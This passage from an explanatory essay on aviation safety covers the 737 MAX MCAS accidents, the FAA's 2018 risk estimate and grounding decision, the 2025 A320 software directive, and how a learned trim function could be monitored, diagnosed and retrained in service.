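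Existing control laws have also surprised pilots. The aircraft at Perpignan followed fixed, documented rules, but its crew did not react when automatic trim stopped with the stabiliser far nose-up. MCAS followed a five-line rule, but it was as opaque to the pilots of Lion Air 610 as any neural network, because nobody had described it to them. A readable rule therefore does not guarantee that pilots will understand the function, and the association's demand for openness should apply to conventional software too.

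A small frozen network meets part of the association's definition. Investigators can record its inputs and repeat every step of its calculation, although they may not be able to explain why training produced its particular weights. To address the warning about undisclosed answers, an input check can switch the network off and alert the crew when inputs fall outside its domain.

Refusing even limited authority is harder to justify for trim, because conventional automatic trim on an airliner can already move the stabiliser much further than one degree. If a separate device limits a learned function to one degree and a switch turns it off, pilots can remember the worst it can do and how to stop it. MAX pilots could not do that in 2018. The association's objection is much stronger against a network with full authority. Pilots could then learn from the manual how to switch the network off and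 how the aircraft flies without it, but could learn little for certain about what it would do while it was on.

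## Monitoring and changing the function in service

Pilots who know what a trim function should do can report when it does something else. Those reports matter because a fleet soon flies far more hours than any test programme, in conditions the engineers did not choose. Somebody must then decide whether the reports justify warning crews, changing the software or grounding the aircraft.

### Records and reviewers

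The useful records for a trim function are the readings of both angle-of-attack vanes, the airspeed, the function's commands, the stabiliser's position, the pilots' column and switch inputs, and the software version. Accident investigators get most of this from the flight recorders. To find problems before an accident, airlines also have to search data from ordinary flights for events such as trim movements that the pilot immediately reversed.

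The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes how the FAA handles reports of accidents, defects and crew concerns. Its engineers filter the reports, then decide through discussion whether a problem is urgent. If it is, the FAA can issue an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to operators, and do the full analysis later. Otherwise, the engineers estimate the risk numerically. A review board then considers the corrective action.

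Much of the data comes through a shared system with 104 sources. In 2022 the system held no worldwide operational data, and requests could take months. Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines both flew outside the United States, so a system like this could easily miss early signs of a fault like the one in MCAS.

Only the FAA's Administrator can ground a fleet. No calculated level of risk automatically leads to grounding, and the National Academies agreed that engineers should not have a fixed threshold for grounding. It is therefore essential that the Administrator sees the risk calculation.

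### The directive after Lion Air 610

Indonesian investigators shared the first analysis of the flight recorder with the FAA on 4 November 2018, six days after the accident. The FAA made a preliminary risk assessment the next day, warned other authorities on 6 November and issued its emergency directive on 7 November. The directive required crews who met certain symptoms to follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure, but it did not name MCAS. The FAA meant it as an interim measure and told Boeing to change the software.

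The crew that had landed the same aircraft the night before was central to this decision. In its later account, the FAA says it concluded from that flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could identify and handle the failure. That was a lot to infer from one crew, especially since it had a third pilot in the cockpit and the next crew had faced the same fault and lost the aircraft.

### The estimate of 15 accidents

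On 3 December 2018, FAA engineers estimated what would happen if Boeing never fixed MCAS. In the method the National Academies describe, the risk to a fleet is:

expected number of faults × probability that a fault leads to an accident × severity

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, the engineers assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a 30-year life and one crew in 100 failing to respond properly. They also assumed that an accident would kill everyone on board and some people on the ground. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the result as 15.4 accidents and 2,921 deaths. A result above 0.02 requires at least an airworthiness directive, and 15.4 is 770 times that threshold.

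The estimate implies roughly 1,500 dangerous sensor faults over the life of the fleet. If every aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would fly 432 million hours in that time, so the accident rate would be about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is 36 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

The table shows how much depended on the crews. Its last column applies the same rate to 300 aircraft over eight months. These are roughly the size of the fleet and the time left before July 2019, when the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix. The flying hours are assumed and do not come from the FAA.

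| Crews that fail to recover | Accidents over the fleet's life | Expected accidents before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.1 |

The lifetime result would fall to 0.02 only if no more than one crew in 77,000 failed. At a December 2019 hearing of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published as *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, pointed out that one of the first two crews to face the fault had crashed. If one crew in 100 failed, the chance that at least one of the first two would fail would be only about 2 per cent.

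Two encounters are a tiny sample, and the FAA examined them only because one had ended in an accident, so the failure rate may look worse than it was. Later crews also had the directive to help them, but nobody had tested whether it would cut failures to one in 100. The National Academies found that the FAA's method did not adequately describe the uncertainty in its inputs. A range of results like the one in the table would have shown the review board how much it was relying on a guess.

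### What the FAA said later

The board reviewed the estimate on 11 December 2018, and the MAX stayed in service. Steve Dickson, who became FAA Administrator in August 2019, said the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS (FlightGlobal, 2019). Boeing said its analysis agreed with the FAA's, and that the board had considered the directive and Boeing's bulletin sufficient until the new software was ready.

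This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The estimate of fifteen accidents covered 30 years, and on the FAA's assumption the expected number for the next eight months was about 0.02. If half the crews failed, the expected number was about one.

Dickson also told the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air accident at the time. In written answers quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, he accepted that the agency had known a faulty sensor had made MCAS trim the aircraft nose-down. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff that he did not know the details of the estimate. He defended waiting for the software by saying that "pilots are part of the system". The committee could not establish which senior officials had seen the estimate.

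Boeing delivered nearly 150 MAX aircraft between the two accidents, bringing the fleet to 387. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after Ethiopian 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, once satellite tracking data and wreckage had linked the two accidents. FlightGlobal reports that a new risk analysis completed on 12 March supported the decision. The FAA therefore required evidence of a common cause before grounding the fleet. Since it already knew that MCAS was unsafe and that the fix was months away, it could reasonably have grounded the fleet until there was evidence that the accidents were not connected.

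### The A320 software case of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, and at least 15 people needed hospital treatment. Airbus identified a malfunction in an elevator and aileron computer as a possible cause. The case concerned control of those surfaces, not stabiliser trim, and the software was not learned.

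Airbus announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed. The vulnerable software version was L104. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day, and the FAA followed with its own. In its directive, EASA described the loss of height as brief and limited, but warned that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. The directive took effect at the end of 29 November, and airlines then had to fit a computer with safe software before each affected aircraft's next flight. For most aircraft this meant reloading the previous version, L103+, which took a few hours, but some older aircraft needed different hardware.

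About 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half of the A320 family in service. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 still needed the change. The explanation was less certain. EASA called the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor", and radiation specialists pointed out that the Sun had not been unusually active that day. A cosmic ray from outside the solar system could corrupt a computer's memory in the same way as solar radiation.

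| | 737 MAX | A320 family |
|---|---|---|
| First event | Accident on 29 October 2018, 189 deaths | Upset on 30 October 2025, no deaths |
| Emergency directive | After 9 days | After 29 days |
| What it required | Crews follow a procedure if the fault occurs | Airlines remove the vulnerable software before further flight |
| What safety then depended on | Pilots' recognition and speed | The earlier software |
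| Time to a technical fix | About two years, including 20 months on the ground | A few days for most aircraft |

The A320 response was much safer because it removed the suspected fault without requiring pilots to do anything new. It was also much cheaper. Airbus could return to an earlier software version with a service record, but Boeing had no MAX software without MCAS. Because MCAS had no separate off switch, Boeing and the FAA could only rely on crews, ground the fleet or wait for new software.

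### Watching a learned function's inputs

A learned trim function needs the same records, plus every command its independent monitor blocked and every time its inputs left the operational design domain. The simplest way to detect such inputs is to compare each one with its permitted range, but this misses unusual combinations. A speed of 180 knots, a heavy aircraft and a far-forward centre of gravity might each be within range even if the training data contained no flight with all three. The software can also measure how far the current inputs are from the nearest training examples, and record or reject those that are too far.

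Fleet records can also reveal patterns that no single flight would show, such as aircraft spending more time at a high angle of attack than the safety case assumed. Dangerous outputs could then occur more often than the safety case allows, even though every input is inside the domain.

Serious failures are too rare to count, so engineers have to watch for early signs of them. In a fleet flying 3 million hours a year, a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would occur about once every three years. If the monitor normally blocks one command per 1,000 hours, the same fleet produces about 58 blocked commands a week. An update that doubled this to 115 would stand out within days. The count excludes errors that the monitor allows through, so engineers should also look for an increase in pilots trimming against the function.

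### Finding the cause of a wrong command

Since engineers can't trace a frozen network's wrong command to a line of code, they start by replaying the recorded inputs through an exact copy. If the copy gives a different command, the installed network, the computer or the recording is at fault. Corrupted memory, as suspected on the A320, could cause such a mismatch. In the usual 32-bit format, changing one bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Regularly comparing the stored weights' checksum with its known value would catch most such errors, but not corruption of a value during the calculation.

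If the copy repeats the wrong command, the error comes from the training or from the inputs. Engineers can change one input at a time to see which ones affect the command, look for similar cases in the training data, and check whether those cases had the right answers. They can also use a solver to map the region where the command is wrong. Suppose the network trims 0.8 degrees too far at 210 to 225 knots with an aft centre of gravity, and the training data contain only three examples from that region. Missing data are then a plausible but unproven cause. The best test is to add data, retrain and see whether the error disappears.

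Correcting the network takes time, and aircraft are flying meanwhile. Engineers can protect them sooner by changing the written rules around the network so that it cannot trim in the region where it is faulty. Such a change is easy to test and, unlike the 2018 directive, does not depend on a crew recognising the fault.

### How much evidence a retrained network needs

When programmers correct a conventional function, they can use the links between requirements and code to find what the change affects, and repeat the tests for those parts. Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, so it may remove an error at 220 knots but create another at 280. Retesting therefore starts with the full set of tests.

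Engineers can reuse some of the earlier evidence if they compare the old and new networks. They could use a solver to check whether the two networks' commands ever differ by more than 0.1 degrees outside the repaired region. If the solver proves that they do not, much of the evidence for a single command still applies, with the margin reduced by 0.1 degrees. Small differences can still add up over repeated commands, so engineers would need to repeat the tests of whole flights. The new version also needs fresh test cases, including some from the repaired region, because the flight that exposed the error can't serve as independent evidence once it is in the training data.

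The manufacturer can also install the new network without connecting it to the trim motor, and record the commands it would have given. Three months on the example fleet would give 750,000 hours. If the network gave no dangerous commands in that time, the true rate of such commands would be below about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95 per cent confidence. That would be low enough if a dangerous command were classified as major, but not if it were classified as hazardous. The test would also not show how pilots respond to the new network, because they would not feel its trim movements.

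### When an earlier version is safe

Returning to an earlier network can be worse than keeping a faulty one. The manufacturer presumably replaced the old version for a reason, and going back may restore an error that is more dangerous than the new one. The aircraft may have changed too, with different vanes, new monitor limits or a revised manual. Before approving a return, engineers should check that:

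- the fault is absent from the old version, by replaying the recorded inputs through it;
- the old version's known errors are tolerable on today's routes and aircraft;
- it works with the current sensors, computer and monitor;
- pilots have instructions that match it.

They can do this quickly only if they have kept the old weights, training data, training program, conversion tools and test results together, and know which aircraft carries which version. With only the weights, they could reinstall the network but not show what it had learned from. If any check fails, switching the function off is better, provided the aircraft is safe without it. The FAA found that the redesigned MAX was safe without MCAS.

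### EASA's proposals for monitoring and updates

EASA's second concept paper asks manufacturers to decide before approval which data they will record for a continuing safety assessment. They then have to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods, use the service data to check that their design assumptions still hold, and correct any shortcomings. The paper also calls for monitoring whether inputs stay inside the operational design domain, and for recordings that let investigators explain the system's behaviour afterwards. Its configuration-management objective covers the data and training as well as the finished model, so that developers can reproduce an earlier version.

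The proposed rules bar learning in operation, so an update would come from retraining the network on the ground, and the manufacturer would have to treat the new network as a design change. Under existing European rules, a change is major if it appreciably affects airworthiness, and a retrained trim network would often do so. EASA's concept paper leaves the manufacturer to propose the thresholds and the amount of new evidence.

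For a trim function, each threshold should specify the action to take when it is crossed. A manufacturer could commit to switching the network off across the fleet if blocked commands doubled for a week, or if the monitor missed even one wrong movement. It would have to agree this with EASA before the first delivery, while neither is under pressure to keep a fleet of several hundred aircraft flying.
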